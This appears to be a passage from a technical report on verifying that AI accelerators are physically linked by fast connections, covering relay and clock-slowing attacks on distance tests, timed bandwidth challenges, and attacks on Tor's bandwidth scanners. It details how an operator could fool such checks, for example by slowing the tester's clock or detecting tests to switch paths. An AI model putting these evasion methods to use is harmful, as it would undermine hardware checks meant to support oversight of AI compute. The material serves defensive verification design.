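With a wait of 2 milliseconds and a difference of 40 parts per million, this is 40 nanoseconds, or 12 metres. In the experiment, Anliker and colleagues used a wait of 5 milliseconds and reduced a measured distance of 10 metres to about zero. They used two software-controlled radios costing about $1,000 and about $400 of other parts. They also reduced a measured distance of 5 metres to zero when the attacker had no access to the room containing the second device.

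Mix-Down leaves every bit of the message intact, so encryption and unpredictable pulses do not stop it. A second mode, in which each device times the other, prevents the attack. But Anliker and colleagues calculated that, under a draft of the next standard, another attack could shorten the measured distance by more than 90 metres in either mode, because the draft spreads each message over several milliseconds.

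These attacks don't transfer directly to a cable, except for the clock attack, which a cheating operator can carry out more directly with accelerators. A radio receiver has to find the earliest copy of a signal among its reflections, whereas a wired port can time a particular bit. Radio designers also have to work with weak signals, and Rezaee and colleagues note that the defences against two well-known attacks make communication less reliable. Their own scheme uses many disguised pulses for each bit and cuts a relay's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.0131 per bit. Wired links have stronger signals, so they should be able to use strict checks.

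### Slowing the tester's clock

A chip often takes its reference clock from the circuit board, which the operator owns. If the operator slows that clock, chip A counts fewer ticks during each round trip and chip B seems closer than it is. A car's owner has no reason to slow the clock in the car's receiver, so radio research mostly assumes that the tester's clock may be inaccurate but hasn't been tampered with.

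Suppose that A's clock runs at a fraction r of its proper speed. A round trip that really takes T then seems to take r × T. If A's limit is L, B passes when r × T is no greater than L, so the operator needs

r ≤ L / T

If a genuine link has 2 metres of cable and a turnaround time of 160 nanoseconds, and the round-trip limit is 180 nanoseconds, adding 10 metres of cable raises the round trip to 280 nanoseconds. To pass, the operator has to run A's clock at 180/280 of its proper speed, or 36% slow.

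If the same slow clock also drives B, the operator has to slow it further. B then takes longer to answer, but A's count is slowed equally, so A still measures the turnaround as 160 nanoseconds. Only the travel time seems shorter. To make 120 nanoseconds of travel look like 20, the clock has to run at a sixth of its proper speed.

| Extra cable to hide | Slowdown if only A's clock is slow | Slowdown if both clocks are slow |
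|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5% | 33% |
| 10 m | 36% | 83% |
| 100 m | 85% | 98% |
| 1 km | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Small clock errors hardly matter here. The 40-parts-per-million clock error that produced a 12-metre error in ultra-wideband would produce an error of less than a millimetre with a turnaround time of 160 nanoseconds. To cheat this way, the operator would have to change the clock rate by a very large amount, which is easier to detect.

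The link itself provides some protection against a slowed clock. A's port multiplies its reference clock up to the link's bit rate, using circuits that work only over a limited range of frequencies. The clocks at the two ends must also run at nearly the same rate. PCIe, for example, has traditionally allowed each clock to be at most 300 parts per million off its nominal frequency. A relay could hide a mismatch from B by receiving at one rate and sending at another, but A's own port would still have to work at the slower rate. The manufacturer should therefore make the timer count ticks of the same clock that sets the bit rate. If the timer has its own external clock, the operator can slow that clock without disturbing the link.

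A could also check the external clock against an oscillator inside the chip. The simplest type, a ring oscillator, is a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Its speed varies with temperature and voltage and from chip to chip, so even after calibration it might be wrong by several percent. That error would be too large for ultra-wideband but is acceptable here, because if A stops the test whenever the two clocks disagree by more than 10%, the operator can hide at most 20 nanoseconds, or 2 metres of cable.

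The operator also controls the chip's power and cooling, and could lower the voltage to slow a ring oscillator, then slow the external clock to match. A voltage regulator on the chip would make this harder, as would several oscillators that respond differently to voltage and heat. Anliker and colleagues doubt that monitoring clock drift can protect ultra-wideband, because clocks also change speed as they warm up, which would cause false alarms. A 10% threshold on an accelerator leaves much more room for such harmless changes.

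The remote verifier could check the speed of A's clock against its own clock, which the operator can't tamper with. It would send A two messages 100 seconds apart and ask for a signed count of A's clock ticks between them. If it requires each reply within 100 milliseconds, the operator can distort the interval by at most about 100 milliseconds, so the verifier can measure the average speed of A's clock to about 0.1%.

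But the operator could slow the clock only during the test, which takes far less than 100 seconds. A test of 1,000 rounds lasts about 0.3 milliseconds, so a clock running 36% slow would lose only 0.1 milliseconds, a thousandth of what the verifier tolerates. The verifier therefore has to rely on the on-chip oscillator to detect a brief slowdown. The outside check is useful mainly for calibrating that oscillator over long periods.

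### The impossibility of position proofs

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that when several verifiers at known places try to confirm that a device is at a claimed position, colluding cheats can always deceive them, even if none of the cheats is at that position. This seems to threaten the whole approach of timing tests.

The attack is easiest to see on a line. Verifier 1 is at the left end, verifier 2 is at the right end, and the claimed position P is between them. The verifiers send messages x and y that reach P at the same moment, and an honest device at P immediately returns an answer that depends on both. The cheats proceed as follows:

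1. One cheat waits between verifier 1 and P, and another between P and verifier 2.
2. The left cheat receives x before it would reach P, keeps a copy and sends one to the right cheat. The right cheat does the same with y.
3. The copy of y reaches the left cheat exactly when an honest answer from P would have passed that point. The left cheat now has both messages, calculates the answer and sends it to verifier 1.
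4. The right cheat answers verifier 2 in the same way.

Both of the cheaters' answers reach the verifiers on time. Setting a harder calculation doesn't help, because the cheaters can do any calculation an honest device could. *Private proofs of when and where* (2026) restates this result and confirms that it holds even under computational assumptions.

The proof depends on several premises, not all of which apply to two accelerators. *The Garden-Hose Game* (2011) identifies an important one, that a cheat can store everything it receives and also share it with the other cheats. This is true in a data centre, where the operator can copy any bits on a link and share them over fast private connections. Quantum signals cannot be copied, so researchers have proposed quantum versions of timing tests. According to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), the simple versions fail if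 the cheats share entangled particles, and one of them works only if no more than half the signals are lost.

Another defence is to limit what cheats can store. Chandran and colleagues gave a protocol that is secure if the verifiers can broadcast more random data than the cheats can keep. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the proof also needs a further restriction on the cheats.

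The attack assumes that a device's only credential is its position, but an accelerator like B also has a secret key. If nobody can copy the key, and B's hardware doesn't reveal its answers in advance, a device beside A can't calculate what B would have answered. Chandran and colleagues say that verifiers could avoid the attack by giving every future prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone. An accelerator with a factory-installed key is meant to be such hardware. *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (2021) observes that every known classical protocol that is secure against several cheaters makes some assumption about their hardware.

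The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a link test, but the test depends on the keys staying secret. If the operator extracts B's key, the result's premise holds again and an impostor beside A can pass. Chuang and colleagues have already extracted attestation keys from server CPUs, so a verifier should treat this attack as realistic.

Chandran and colleagues also assume verifiers at known positions who keep accurate time, whereas A is in the operator's building and may run on the operator's clock. Even a perfect test shows only that A and B are close to each other, so the operator could move both to a secret site without changing the result. To detect the move, outside computers at known locations would also have to time A's answers, and internet delays would allow only a rough estimate of A's location.

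### Which attacks a timing test stops

The table lists the attacks by threat case for chips that have answer circuits beside their ports, tie their answers to their identities, place messages at the end of error-correction blocks, and check their clocks against on-chip oscillators. The middle column also applies to B's test of A if only B is honest. A dash means the attack needs a dishonest chip, or that the operator of a dishonest chip would use one of the other attacks instead.

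| Attack | Both chips honest | Only A honest | Neither honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay to another building | Excluded | – | Not addressed |
| Relay to a nearby rack | Made costly | – | Not addressed |
| Distance fraud by early answers | – | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Distance fraud by faster answers | Limited to about 2 metres, by overclocking B | Made costly, and limited to tens of metres | Not addressed |
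| Collusion fraud through altered firmware | – | Made costly | Not addressed |
| Distance hijacking | – | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Symbol-level gains | Excluded beyond a few millimetres | Excluded beyond a few millimetres | Not addressed |
| Moving messages within blocks | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Slowing the tester's clock | Made costly | Made costly | Not addressed |
| Impostor with a stolen key beside the tester | – | Not addressed | Not addressed |
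| Moving both chips to another site | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

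## Can a timed transfer prove that the link is fast?

Even a perfect delay test shows only that two accelerators are close together. To show that the path between them is fast, one accelerator has to fill it with data and time how long the data takes to reach the other.

### The challenge and its bound

A timed bandwidth challenge does this with a keyed digest, a short string calculated from a long message and a secret key. Changing any bit of the message changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly calculate it without the key. If accelerator A tests accelerator B, the steps are:

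1. A and B run a handshake over the link and derive a one-time digest key.
2. The remote verifier sends A a nonce. A combines it with a secret random number to make a seed, and expands the seed into N bytes of random-looking data.
3. A starts its timer and streams the data to B.
4. B calculates the digest while the data arrives and returns it as soon as it has processed the last byte.
5. A stops its timer when the digest arrives, after time T, and checks the digest against its own calculation.
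6. A sends T to B, and both chips sign a report containing T, N, the nonce and the digest.

If B needed every byte, the path carried N bytes in less than T, so its average rate was

rate ≥ N / T

B can't leave much out. If even 16 bytes are missing, its chance of guessing them is 1 in 2^128.

The true capacity is higher than N / T because T also includes the signals' travel time and the end of the digest calculation. If these add 20 microseconds, sending 9 GB over a 900 GB/s link takes 10.02 milliseconds and demonstrates 898 GB/s. Sending 9 MB takes 30 microseconds and demonstrates only 300 GB/s. The transfer therefore has to be large enough that the fixed delays barely affect the result.

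The timer has to cover the whole exchange. If A timed only its own sending, a relay beside A could accept the data at full speed and forward it slowly. If B timed only the arrival, a relay beside B could collect the data slowly and deliver it at full speed. B's signature on T therefore adds little independent evidence. B should also run the challenge in the other direction to guard against a stolen key at A's end.

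### A 9 GB transfer

NVLink 5 carries 900 GB/s each way, so 9 GB takes 10 milliseconds. An 800 Gbit/s network card carries 100 GB/s, so the same transfer takes 90 milliseconds. The table includes other paths, and its times leave out fixed delays. The measured rates come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The two NVLink rates are based on the assumption that the paper's totals cover 12 pairs of GPUs.

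| Path | One-way rate | Time for 9 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6, nominal (as NVIDIA revised it in October 2026) | 1,500 GB/s | 6 ms |
| NVLink 5, nominal | 900 GB/s | 10 ms |
| NVLink 5, measured without encryption | 764 GB/s | 11.8 ms |
| NVLink 5, measured with encryption | 673 GB/s | 13.4 ms |
| 1,600 Gbit/s network card | 200 GB/s | 45 ms |
| 800 Gbit/s network card | 100 GB/s | 90 ms |
| 400 Gbit/s network card | 50 GB/s | 180 ms |
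| PCIe, measured with encryption | About 10 GB/s | 900 ms |

A limit of 10 milliseconds would fail genuine hardware. A limit of 15 milliseconds, which corresponds to 600 GB/s, would pass an encrypted NVLink 5 connection and still fail any single network card in the table.

The difference between 15 and 90 milliseconds is so large that A doesn't need special timing circuits beside its port. Confidential mode disables the GPU's usual event timers, but Asad and Grunseid used another timer on the chip. A manufacturer might therefore be able to add this test to existing chips through signed firmware.

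The remote verifier can also check the result against its own clock, so that slowing A's clock would not help the operator. If A repeats the 9 GB transfer 100 times, the run takes about 1.3 seconds over encrypted NVLink and 9 seconds through an 800 Gbit/s card. The verifier can easily tell these apart, even with 100 milliseconds of uncertainty from internet delays.

### Why a few packets are not enough

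Ordinary tools for estimating internet speeds are designed to avoid large transfers. *On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques* (Karame, Gubler and Čapkun, 2009) showed that the computer under test can easily make two common kinds of these tools give false estimates.

The one-packet method sends packets of different sizes and times their round trips. Larger packets take longer to transmit, so the rate is the difference in size divided by the difference in time. A cheat can delay its replies to the small packets, which shrinks the time difference and makes the link seem faster. On a 10 Mbit/s line, the round trips for packets of 58 and 1,514 bytes differ by about 1.16 milliseconds. Delaying the small packet's reply by 1.05 milliseconds reduces this to 0.12 milliseconds, the difference expected at 100 Mbit/s. Karame and colleagues passed off a 10 Mbit/s connection as a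 100 Mbit/s one in experiments.

In the packet-pair method, the tester sends two large packets back to back. The slowest link in the path spreads them apart, and the tester calculates that link's rate from the gap between the replies. A cheating device can wait for both packets and then send its replies with any gap. The replies are short, so the slow link doesn't spread them apart again.

A relay between accelerators could use the same trick. At 900 GB/s, a 1,500-byte packet takes 1.7 nanoseconds to send, and the relay could easily store two and release them together. It can't do this with a 9 GB transfer, because A's timer keeps running while the relay collects the data. Karame and colleagues likewise found that timing the transfer of a large block prevents a cheat from claiming more than the path's real capacity. On a 0.8 Mbit/s connection, blocks of 50 to 100 KB, which took half a second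 to a second to send, were enough for a rough estimate.

A large transfer doesn't stop an operator from making a fast link look slow, since B can delay its digest. *On the Security of End-to-End Measurements Based on Packet-Pair Dispersions* (2012) proposes ways to detect delays inserted within a packet pair. In the 2009 experiments, a combination of statistical checks classified about three quarters of 200 computers correctly. That accuracy is too low to justify accusing an operator of hiding a link, so the challenge is mainly useful for confirming links the operator has declared.

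### Data that nobody can predict or shorten

The bound fails if the operator can send something shorter than the data. If half of each message were zeros, the operator could send 4.5 GB in place of 9 GB and double the apparent rate. When B may be dishonest, A therefore can't rely on timing its ordinary traffic, since model data may be compressible. Random data avoids this problem because it has no patterns to exploit.

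A leaked seed is much worse because a seed might be 32 bytes long, about 280 million times shorter than the 9 GB it produces. Suppose A and B are both honest but the operator learns A's seed before the test. A device beside B can then regenerate the data and feed it into B's NVLink port at full speed, while the seed or the digest crosses a slow network. A would record a time close to 10 milliseconds, even though the only fast link would be between B and the device.

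This is why the verifier's nonce can't serve as the seed. It reaches A through the operator's network, so the operator can read it first. A has to combine the nonce with a secret number from its own hardware and keep the resulting seed inside the chip until the timer stops. Encrypting the link adds protection, because the device beside B would also need the session keys to produce packets that B accepts.

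After the test, A can reveal the seed and the digest key, so the remote verifier can repeat the digest calculation without receiving 9 GB over the internet. Asad and Grunseid report that one CPU core can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s with AES. At that speed, regenerating the data would take about 0.65 seconds.

### A digest that only B can calculate

If a dishonest B only had to sign an unkeyed hash of the data, an accomplice beside A could receive the 9 GB, hash it, and send B the 32-byte result to sign, so the path to B would need almost no capacity. Using a secret key throughout the hash calculation prevents this, unless B gives the accomplice the key. To stop B from sharing it, the manufacturer could keep the one-time key in hardware that the firmware can't read, as with the stored answers in a distance test.

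An impostor beside A that holds B's long-term key can also return a correct digest on time. Karame and colleagues describe the same problem on the internet, where a cheat can share its credentials with other computers and then claim any rate up to that of the fastest one.

The impostor must still keep up with the link. An ordinary server that runs AES at 13.9 GB/s per core would need about 65 cores just to process 900 GB/s, plus NVLink hardware to receive the data. The operator might find it easier to use another genuine accelerator as the impostor. A's report about the link would then be true, but the chip at the other end would not be the one the verifier meant to check.

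Karame and colleagues concluded that a full defence probably requires trusted equipment next to the device under test, such as a router that measures the last link and signs the result. In *Towards trustworthy network measurements* (2013), Karame later proposed using programmable network switches for this. NVLink switches in a rack could also measure links and sign the results if they had suitable timers and keys that the operator couldn't extract.

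### Bandwidth puzzles

Colluding receivers are also a problem in file-sharing networks that reward users for uploading. Two users can report a transfer that never happened, and a third party has no direct way to check. *Making Peer-Assisted Content Distribution Robust to Collusion Using Bandwidth Puzzles* (Reiter, Sekar and colleagues, 2009) proposes testing whether the supposed receivers have the file.

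The verifier sends each receiver a short key and a hash value. The key expands into many lists of positions in the file. For each list, the receiver reads the bits at those positions and hashes them, until a hash matches the value the verifier sent. It then returns a second hash of that list's bits. With the settings used in the tests, a 1 MB file gives about 6,900 lists of 30 positions. A receiver that has the file tries about half of the lists on average, while one without it has to fetch or guess the missing bits.

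The verifier sends all the puzzles at the same time and rejects late answers so that one user with the file can't solve everyone else's puzzles in turn. Reiter and colleagues proved, for an idealised hash function, that a small group of colluders must each download an amount roughly proportional to the file's size to solve their puzzles. This holds on average, even if each already has a small part of the file. In a test with 10,050 receivers, one server delivered all the puzzles within 450 milliseconds.

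The weak point was that computers vary in speed, so a time limit that a slow one could meet gave a fast one time to solve about seven puzzles. Accelerators of the same model differ much less in speed, so their limit could be tighter. A link test also doesn't need puzzles, because A can create new data for every run. But the challenges must be simultaneous, or the operator can use one expensive relay to pass many tests in turn.

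### Many network cards in parallel

One network card is too slow to meet the 15-millisecond limit, but an operator can split the data among several. Six 800 Gbit/s cards or three 1,600 Gbit/s cards would carry 600 GB/s, which just meets the limit if the relay wastes no capacity. Nine 800 Gbit/s cards would match NVLink 5's nominal rate. Each path needs a card at both ends, so the relay needs twice as many cards in total.

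Karame and colleagues thought that splitting a packet pair across different internet paths would almost never work, because a cheater would need to know the state of the network very accurately. Needing this knowledge is much less of an obstacle in a data centre, where the operator owns every path.

The NVLink hardware may be harder to provide than the cards. The data leaves A through its NVLink port, so the relay needs hardware at both ends that can pass 600 GB/s between NVLink and the network. If the operator adapts ordinary GPUs for this, their PCIe ports become the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s into a B200 over unencrypted PCIe. At that rate, the relay would need 12 GPUs at each end to fake one link. A custom chip could avoid this but would be expensive to develop.

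The operator's cost also depends on how many pairs the verifier tests at once. Suppose the operator claims to have a 72-GPU rack but has put 36 of the GPUs at each of two sites. If the verifier tests one pair at a time, the operator can use the same 12 cards (six per site) for every pair that spans the two sites. At an assumed price of $2,000 per card, the cards would cost $24,000, not counting cables and NVLink hardware.

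The verifier could instead test 36 pairs at once and cover all 2,556 pairs in 71 rounds. On average, about 18 transfers in each round would cross between the sites. The operator would need roughly 110 cards at each site, or $440,000 worth at the same assumed price. Filling every port at once also makes it harder to hide undeclared links.

These figures are for NVLink 5. Matching NVLink 6's revised rate of 1,500 GB/s would take eight 1,600 Gbit/s cards at each end.

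A relay that passes the test has carried the data at 600 GB/s or more, so the test proves the capacity of the whole path between A and B, but not that the path is a single cable. An operator who builds such a relay has a connection fast enough for most uses of NVLink, except exchanges that depend on very short delays.

### Several testers at once

A single tester is a weak point if the operator may have stolen its key. Sheng, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Backhaul*, designed a challenge that tolerates some dishonest testers. It measures the internet connections of wireless hotspots, whose owners may earn more for a faster connection. (The anonymity network Tor also has to measure relays it can't trust.)

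Each tester sends signed packets, timed so that all the testers' packets arrive together and queue at the hotspot's connection. Once the hotspot has received enough packets, it returns a hash to each tester. The verifier divides the amount of data by the median of the testers' times.

A dishonest tester can withhold its packets to make the connection look slow. To make it look fast, the tester can send its packets over a hidden link, which the paper calls a rushing attack. It can also give the hotspot its signing key, so that the hotspot can create the packets itself. This has the same effect as leaking a seed. To compensate, the verifier multiplies the measured rate by

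(n − 2f) / (n − f)

where n is the number of testers and f is the largest number that might be dishonest. Sheng and colleagues proved that the corrected rate can't exceed the true one if fewer than a third of the testers are dishonest.

In experiments, ten testers measured a 1,000 Mbit/s connection as 921 Mbit/s in a 100-millisecond test that used about 14 MB of data. On a 250 Mbit/s connection, two dishonest testers used a rushing attack to raise the measured rate to 331 Mbit/s, and the correction reduced it to 249. The correction also penalises honest owners. With no attack, it credited the same connection with only 184 of the 246 Mbit/s measured.

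The hotspot spent 10.2 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond test calculating hashes, a rate of about 1.2 GB/s. An accelerator would have to hash more than 700 times as fast, or a genuine link would look slow. It could do this by hashing many blocks in parallel and combining the results.

The conference version of *Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) adds a lower-overhead variant without signatures. Each tester commits to a seed, expands it into random data, and reveals the seed afterwards. Without signatures, a tester can deny having sent particular packets, so the correction factor falls to (n − 3f) / (n − f). With two dishonest testers out of ten, that is 0.5 instead of 0.75. DAWN, a decentralised internet network, uses a practical descendant of *Proof of Backhaul*. According to DAWN's *Proof of Bandwidth Validation*, dozens of "watchtower" nodes send data to a node at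 once to test its capacity.

The method would suit accelerators that share a switch. On an eight-GPU board, the other seven GPUs could all send data to B. If the verifier allows for two stolen keys, the factor is 3/5, so a measured 900 GB/s counts as 540 GB/s. In a 72-GPU rack, with the other 71 GPUs as testers and the same allowance, the factor is 67/69, so 900 GB/s counts as 874 GB/s. However, the result is B's total incoming capacity, not the capacity of its path to any one GPU.

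### The interruption to useful work

The chips have to pause other traffic during the test, or a genuine link may seem slow. With encrypted NVLink 5, testing all 2,556 pairs in 71 rounds of 36 would take about one second in each direction. NVLink can carry data both ways at once, so both directions could be tested together. Running this one-second test every hour would use 0.03% of the rack's time. Testing the pairs one after another would take about 34 seconds, or 1% of an hour.

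Stopping and restarting the work could take longer than the transfers. If it added ten seconds per test, testing the whole rack every hour would take up about 0.3% of the rack's time. A training run across many racks stalls if one rack stops, so the operator would want to test all the racks at the same moment. The best time is between training steps, but the verifier should choose the step unpredictably. Otherwise, the operator could connect a genuine link just before each test.

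Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, roughly guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% for verification hardware in typical cases, and 5% if regulations require it. An hourly test fits within either figure, but keeping NVLink encryption on all the time may not, because it slowed training by 10 to 13% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements.

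The verifier could also use less data. A 90 MB transfer takes about 0.15 milliseconds over encrypted NVLink, including 20 microseconds of fixed delay, and about 0.92 milliseconds through an 800 Gbit/s card. All 71 rounds would then take roughly 11 milliseconds over NVLink. But fixed delays would affect the result more, and the remote verifier could no longer check a single run with its own clock.

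### Testing delay and bandwidth together

Distance barely affects the result of a bandwidth challenge. Ten kilometres of cable adds 100 microseconds to the round trip, which is only 1% of a 10-millisecond test. A delay test can detect that distance, but a nearby connection with very little capacity can pass it.

If the two tests are run separately, the operator could pass them using two different paths, even though neither path could pass both tests. One path would have low delay but too little bandwidth for the transfer. It might be a simple device that copies a 100 GB/s signal to the next rack. The other, which might be a set of nine network cards, could carry the transfer but would add too much delay. The relay would send the delay challenges along the first path and the 9 GB transfer along the second.

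A joint test closes this gap by hiding the delay challenges inside the large transfer. A streams encrypted data at full speed and inserts short challenges at unpredictable points. B's port answers each challenge immediately, and B returns the digest at the end. Traffic in the other direction hides B's answers. Without the session keys, the relay can't distinguish the packets that contain challenges from the rest, so it can't single them out to send along the quick path.

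The quick path in this example can carry only a ninth of the data. If A sends 100 challenges and requires 90 prompt answers, the relay will get about 11 through in time. It would get even fewer through if B accepted packets only in order, since a packet on the quick path would have to wait for earlier ones on the slow path.

Like any precise delay test, the joint test needs answer circuits beside the port. Its time limit must be looser than for an idle link, because A can no longer run 1,000 rounds and keep only the shortest. If it did, the relay would need only one unusually fast packet. A full link also has longer queues, especially at a switch. With an uncertainty of one microsecond, the test would still exclude ordinary network cards, however many the operator used.

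The table assumes that uncertainty for the delay and joint tests, and a 15-millisecond limit for the 9 GB transfer.

| What connects A to the other end | Delay test | Bandwidth test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100 GB/s signal-copying device, with B in the next rack | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nine network cards at each end, with B in another building | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Both of these paths, with the traffic divided between them | Passes | Passes | Fails |
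| A 900 GB/s signal-copying device, with B in the next rack | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A genuine NVLink cable to an impostor with B's key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

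## What does Tor's bandwidth measurement teach?

The timed transfer between accelerators has a close precedent in Tor, an anonymity network that has tested the speed of untrusted machines since 2011. Tor hides who is communicating with whom by sending each connection through three volunteer-run nodes. (Tor calls its nodes relays, but it lists them publicly, whereas a relay on a chip link is hidden.) 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard* counted 10,043 nodes in 2026, with a total capacity of 1,290 Gbit/s. Users' software chooses fast nodes more often to avoid overloading slow ones, so Tor needs an estimate of each node's speed. A spy who runs nodes therefore has a reason to overstate their speed. The more connections pass through the spy's nodes, the more often the spy controls both the first and last node of a connection and can identify the user by matching traffic at the two ends.

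### Self-reports and TorFlow

At first, Tor relied on the speeds its nodes reported. *TorFlow* (Perry, 2009) says that users' software chose nodes by the highest speed each reported reaching in a 24-hour period. A dishonest operator could report any number. Honest reports were inaccurate too, because a node that received little traffic never reached its full speed. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) describes flooding thousands of nodes with traffic for 20 seconds each. The network's reported capacity then rose by about 200 Gbit/s, or about 50%.

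Perry's TorFlow checks these reports with test downloads. It sorts the nodes by speed into groups of 50 and repeatedly downloads a file through pairs of nodes from the same group. It then multiplies each node's reported speed by the ratio of its measured speed to the average to get the node's weight, which determines its share of connections. Several authorities run their own scans, and Tor uses the median of their results.

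*PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on TorFlow in a simulated network of 498 nodes. The attacking node reported a false speed and dropped all traffic except the test downloads, which were easy to recognise because they came from known addresses and passed through two nodes instead of three. The node's real traffic fell from 22.5 to 0.2 MiB/s, while its share of the network's weight rose from 7% to 11%. Its weight per unit of bandwidth provided therefore rose by a factor of (22.5 / 0.2) × (11 / 7), or about 177.

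### Nodes that measure each other

Measuring ordinary traffic avoids the need for recognisable tests. *EigenSpeed* (Snader and Borisov, 2009) proposes that each node record the speed of its normal connections to the others. It combines these records into a score for each node, giving more weight to observations by fast nodes. (The scores are the principal eigenvector of the table of speeds.) If two nodes report different speeds for the connection between them, EigenSpeed uses the lower one, so a node acting alone can't inflate its score.

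Two colluding nodes can inflate their bandwidth scores by both reporting a very fast connection between them. In Snader and Borisov's simulation, this raised their scores fourfold. A filter for unusual reports then removed seven of the ten colluding nodes, and the other three gained little.

Johnson and colleagues found stronger attacks on EigenSpeed. Colluding nodes that gave good service only to the nodes EigenSpeed treated as trusted could inflate their weight 7.4 to 28.1 times. In other attacks, attackers with at most 3% of the network's bandwidth could make the filter class 2% to 20% of the honest nodes as suspicious. Tor never used EigenSpeed. In a comment in Tor Project's *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, a developer explains that the version based on ordinary traffic could not measure fast nodes.

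In PeerFlow, which Johnson and colleagues designed to replace Tor's measurement system, nodes report the total data they exchange with each other. The authorities discard the highest and lowest reports, and give more weight to reports from nodes that have already carried a lot of traffic. Attackers with up to 4% of the network's capacity can inflate their own weight about 4.5 times. If trusted nodes provide a fraction τ of the capacity, even larger groups can inflate their weight by at most 2/τ times, which is 10 times if τ is 20%.

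PeerFlow is slow, however. It adds random noise to each count to protect users' privacy, so it must wait until the real traffic is much larger than the noise. The median measurement time, weighted by capacity, was 27.7 hours, and some slow nodes needed more than 14 days.

### FlashFlow

Traudt and colleagues returned to test traffic, but made each node demonstrate its full capacity. FlashFlow works as follows:

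1. An authority picks a random 30-second slot and keeps it secret from the node until the test begins.
2. Several measurers together send the node random data, in packets called cells, faster than it should be able to handle.
3. The node decrypts each cell and returns it.
4. The measurers check the contents of about one returned cell in 100,000.
5. The authority adds up the returned data and the users' traffic for each second, and takes the median second as the node's capacity.

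The random checks cover only the test cells. At 1 Gbit/s, a node handles about 7.3 million cells of 514 bytes in 30 seconds, and the measurers check about 73 of them. A node that fakes 1% of its replies has a 48% chance of escaping detection, but one that fakes 10% has only about a 0.07% chance, so a few random checks are enough to prevent large-scale faking.

The node itself reports how much user traffic it carries, and nobody checks that figure. FlashFlow limits the effect of a false report by counting user traffic only up to a quarter of the total. A node that carries no user traffic but claims the maximum can inflate its result by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33.

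### What Tor uses in 2026

Tor's newer scanners, including sbws and the more recent onbasca, keep TorFlow's basic method. According to their documentation, both download data through two nodes and scale the results as TorFlow does. The Tor Project's *How Bandwidth Scanners Monitor The Tor Network* gives 2018 as the start of work on sbws. Tor's developers received the FlashFlow proposal in 2020. One concern in the Tor Project discussion was that malicious measurers could use up the nodes' bandwidth, and the reply was that measurers would be trusted parties.

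Seven authorities ran scanners in December 2026, and their results for the same node can differ. Nothing to Hide's *View Relay "FlashBoa"* shows one node that six of the seven had measured, with the highest result twice the lowest.

*TorMult* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make sbws count the same capacity more than once. An attacker runs several nodes on one machine and gives the machine's full speed to whichever node an authority is testing. This works because tests of the same attacker's nodes seldom overlap. Using three months of Tor's records, the paper calculates that ten nodes on one machine would together appear to have 9.91 times its real capacity, and 120 nodes would appear to have 92.52 times. It estimates that ten machines with 100 MB/s each could attract half of Tor's traffic.

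Sendner and colleagues tested the attack only on a private network, because Tor's safety board refused permission for a live test. FlashFlow has the same weakness, and Traudt and colleagues suggest testing suspected pairs of nodes at the same time.

The table compares the systems. The scan time for sbws is an estimate that assumes 10,000 nodes, 39 seconds per test and four tests at a time.

| System | Inflation by cheats | Error without cheating | Time to scan the network |
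|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | No fixed limit | Reported capacity rose about 50% after a flood of test traffic | No scan |
| TorFlow | 177 times | 29% of weight given to the wrong nodes | At least 2 days |
| EigenSpeed | 7.4 to 28.1 times | Correlation above 0.99 between estimated and true speed ranks | 1 day |
| PeerFlow | 4.5 times for small groups, 10 times with 20% trusted nodes | Weights wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average | Over 14 days |
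| FlashFlow | 1.33 times, or more if nodes share a machine | Within 11% in 95% of tests | 5 hours |
| sbws | 9.91 times with ten nodes on one machine, multiplying other attacks | Over 20% | About 27 hours |

### Recognising a link test

A data centre operator could copy the attack on TorFlow by connecting a declared link only during tests and using the chips elsewhere the rest of the time. The operator could easily recognise a test, even if the data is encrypted, because it is a 9 GB transfer that starts just after all other work has stopped. Sendner and colleagues trained a program to recognise Tor's tests from packet headers and timing alone. It needed five packets and less than 0.5 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines missed tests and false alarms, was above 99%.

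That would be fast enough to cheat on a transfer test with a 15-millisecond limit. Suppose an 800 Gbit/s network card carries the first 50 MB while the operator's equipment detects the test. A genuine, encrypted NVLink 5 connection could then carry the remaining 8.95 GB in 13.3 milliseconds, for a total of 13.8 milliseconds. The operator would have only 1.2 milliseconds to switch paths without breaking the connection.

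Sendner and colleagues conclude that only methods with no separate test traffic could fully prevent this kind of cheating. Accelerators are better suited to such methods than Tor nodes, which have no trusted hardware to confirm their reports. On an honest accelerator, circuits beside the port could count and time the ordinary traffic, and the root of trust could sign the totals. If the link is encrypted, a relay without the keys can't compress the data, so ordinary traffic tests the relay's capacity just as well as random data would. The verifier still needs random challenges if the chip at the other end may be dishonest.

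Checks on live traffic also reveal only the capacity that the work uses, which is why Tor's self-reports were too low. Training can fill a link in bursts, which would give a useful reading, but a chip generating text may use very little of its link. In that case, the tester could add random data to the ordinary traffic at unpredictable moments.

### Testing links at the same moment

One machine can pose as 120 Tor nodes because nothing ties a node's identity to its hardware. The key installed in an accelerator at the factory makes this harder. But an operator who has extracted the keys from ten chips could load them into one impostor device that answers each chip's tests in turn. Testing the chips simultaneously can expose this, and can also expose a hidden relay that serves many pairs of chips in turn.

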